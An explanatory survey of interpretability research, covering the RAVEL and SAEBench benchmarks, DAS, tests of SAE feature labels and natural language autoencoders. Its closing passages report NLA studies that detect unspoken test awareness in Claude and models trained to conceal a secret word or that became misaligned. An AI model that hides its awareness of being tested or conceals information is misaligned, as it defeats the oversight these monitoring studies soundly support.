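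A label may also imply that a subspace should work on a kind of input it wasn't trained on. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tests this for subspaces that select which "mental space" a model reads from. A mental space is a setting within a text, such as a character's beliefs, in which different facts may hold. The researchers trained subspaces with DAS on one type of space and tested them on another, counting only the effect beyond that of random subspaces and simpler swaps.

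### RAVEL: changing the country but not the language

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this idea into a benchmark for methods that look for one attribute of a thing at a time. Their dataset covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. The attributes of a city are its country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

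Suppose a method has found a subspace for the continent. The researcher runs Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the subspace's value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". Two scores summarise such tests:

Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value

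Isolation = share of swaps that leave another attribute at the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

The overall disentanglement score is the average of the two. Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty for side effects:

loss = −log p(source's value of the target attribute) + average over the other attributes of −log p(base's value)

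For a country subspace, the loss rewards "Japan" when the model is asked which country Paris is in, and "French" when it is asked what language people there speak. The same addition works for masked neurons. The table gives the best score over all layers, at the last token of the name.

| Method | New cities, people and so on | New question wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
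| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Masked neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

By these definitions, a swap with no effect would score about 50% in a model that answers correctly, because it would pass every isolation test and fail almost every cause test. Only the DAS methods scored well above that level. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score but lowered the isolation score. Multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the state's dimensions.

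High swap accuracy is weak evidence that a subspace's name is right, because the swap can change other attributes too. With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for any attribute of a city tended to change the continent and the time zone as well. Swapping the "continent" subspace, for example, changed the time zone 62% of the time. Swapping a subspace that held the city's identity would have much the same effects.

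The right label can also depend on the layer. At layer 8, the subspace found by multi-task DAS could change a city's country fairly reliably, but it also changed many other facts about the city, and its isolation score was only 0.5. The score rose to 0.8 by layer 16, so "country" is a much better label for the subspace at that layer.

Two pairs of attributes, country with language and latitude with longitude, remained entangled in all five methods that trained on labelled attributes or on swaps. Huang and colleagues take this as possible evidence about how the model organises its knowledge, since there is no guarantee that every pair can be separated. It is also debatable whether changing a city's language along with its country is a failure. If the model derives the language from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan ought to change its language to Japanese, but the isolation score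 requires it to stay French.

That explanation is less convincing for latitude and longitude, because neither determines the other. But they have the same range of possible answers, so the subspaces might partly hold something both kinds of answer share.

### Sparse autoencoders on the same test

Huang and colleagues' comparison put sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at a disadvantage, because a classifier chose the SAE features to swap while DAS trained on the swaps. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training a mask to choose the SAE features. It used 7,000 examples for training, split equally between cause and isolation, and another 3,000 for testing. The test covered a city's country, continent and language, and a Nobel laureate's country of birth, field and gender.

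In tests of more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity. These SAEs learn broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy. They were slightly worse than some other types at reconstructing the state from a few features, which is what SAE training rewards. Accurate reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE separates a country from a language.

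As a reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a combination of multi-task DAS and a mask directly on the task, and it scored 0.87. This score can't be compared with the 60% to 66% in the original study, because the newer test used different models and fewer attributes, and left out latitude and longitude. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs separated attributes better with more than 400 features active at once. Researchers usually prefer 20 to 200 because such features are easier to interpret, so the SAEs that are easiest to label may not separate attributes best.

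Labels for single SAE features can have hidden exceptions. Suppose a feature labelled "starts with S" is active on words that start with S. If another feature already covers a particular S-word, the SAE can use fewer features by leaving the general one inactive on that word. The general feature might then miss 5% of S-words for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. A researcher who looked only at the words on which the feature was most active wouldn't notice the exceptions.

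### Does a feature's description predict the effect of changing it?

Researchers usually name an SAE feature by examining the texts on which it is most active, or by asking a language model to do so. They then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active on other texts. A feature can be active on texts that match its description without affecting the network's answer, so this check doesn't test what happens when someone changes the feature.

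In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-confidence descriptions were often wrong about when the neurons were active, and those neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a similar gap for SAE features. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first for its association with the task barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the state only a quarter as much as the first ablation did. Someone who had labelled either feature "the answer is Turkish" would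 have expected ablating it to lower the probability. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The wider results cover four combinations of model and SAE. When ablating a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the effect would be positive or negative in 91% to 97% of cases. A probe trained on the feature's ordinary activity was right in only 17% to 35%. One likely reason the probe did worse than chance is that it used only the feature's activity at the last token. If a feature was never active there, the probe predicted no change, even if the feature mattered at an earlier token.

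Guo and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. For example, suppose the second coordinate of a network's state, h_2, is 0 on every natural input. Networks with outputs y = h_1 and y = h_1 + 5h_2 then behave identically on all of those inputs, but raising h_2 by 1 leaves the first output unchanged and adds 5 to the second. We can't distinguish the two networks by observing them on ordinary text, but we can by taking a gradient, which measures how the output would respond to the change.

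An SAE feature can closely match a known direction and still be inactive when the true feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, so the true directions were known. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching SAE features were never active when the true feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened with 2 of the 22, and some of the mismatches had cosines close to 1.

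Ignoring the sign of the cosine similarity explains part of this. Suppose the toy model stores feature A along a direction d and feature B along −d. An SAE feature for d is active only when the projection is positive, so it detects A and never B. But its cosine with B's direction is −1, which counts as a perfect match when the sign is ignored. Subtracting d from the state would still steer the model towards B. The label "B" would correctly predict the effect of steering but be useless for detecting B.

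Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven closely matched an SAE direction, and one of those seven directions was inactive when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models. More worryingly, a handful of SAE directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so being nearest to a concept is not always a good reason to name a direction after it.

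### Natural language autoencoders

A short label can't describe everything in a state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that writes several short paragraphs about each one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives a state h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original state. Training adjusts both to reduce

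average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The result is usually given as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing the average state. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this loss requires the descriptions to be readable or true. They made the descriptions readable by first training both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each state, and they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

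The method can also be used to test a description. A researcher edits the description, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds a multiple of the difference between the results to the model's state. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", the description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, and the model then ended the poem with words such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely.

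Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding any mention of odd numbers. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change to the state. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward, which the model held before it chose a number.

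Descriptions have also led the researchers to discoveries they could confirm in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

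They also report that many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For example, a description may say that a text names a particular king when the text only mentions his dynasty. They recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and treating those themes as hypotheses. Removing a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

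### Can a false description rebuild the state?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training score tests the wrong thing, because a description can score well by identifying which state the model is in without being right about what that state does. Suppose a description includes words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the claim that the model is softening bad news. Those words alone may be enough to identify the state. If so, replacing the claim with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, could leave the score almost unchanged. Intervening on the state could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different effects on the output.

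They interpret the experiment on removing claims in the same way. False claims close to the subject of the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as we would expect if claims score well for being near the right state rather than for being true. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, so it isn't evidence about claims such as "the model is planning to deceive the user".

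Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits to the descriptions had real effects, but point out that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also suggest a weaker interpretation of the reward experiment, in which the edit acted like an added instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The state would then affect the choice without necessarily being a belief, so the experiment doesn't support the word "belief". It still works as a test of the label, because "reward" predicted the direction of the change.

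*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports its main point with a direct test of two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal summaries and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. But when Claude checked the claims in their descriptions against the text, it judged 7.6% plausible for the first NLA and 0.7% for the second.

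Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, it still scored 0.67. A small amount of true information may therefore be enough for a good score.

Training also lowered the share of plausible claims in the normal NLA, from 21% to 7.6%. This seems to contradict Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, which reports that explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. But the announcement measured whether the descriptions revealed things like a user's occupation, and a description can do that while getting many details wrong. The Qwen experiment also used a small model and little data. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible,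 along with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its descriptions were more accurate than those of the Qwen NLA, even though its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, drew much the same distinction. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training had worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same states better.

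The disagreement matters most when there is no other way to check a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. Such signs were more common in safety tests than in real conversations, and less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would follow the same pattern. To distinguish the two labels, researchers would need prompts that fit only one of them, such as real requests that look artificial and realistic tests that the model could recognise from other clues.

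Researchers can test the descriptions directly when they already know the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine native languages to test whether the descriptions reveal a writer's native language when the model itself wouldn't mention it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave the verbaliser the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning was harder. On that task, the descriptions did better than a black-box method but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.
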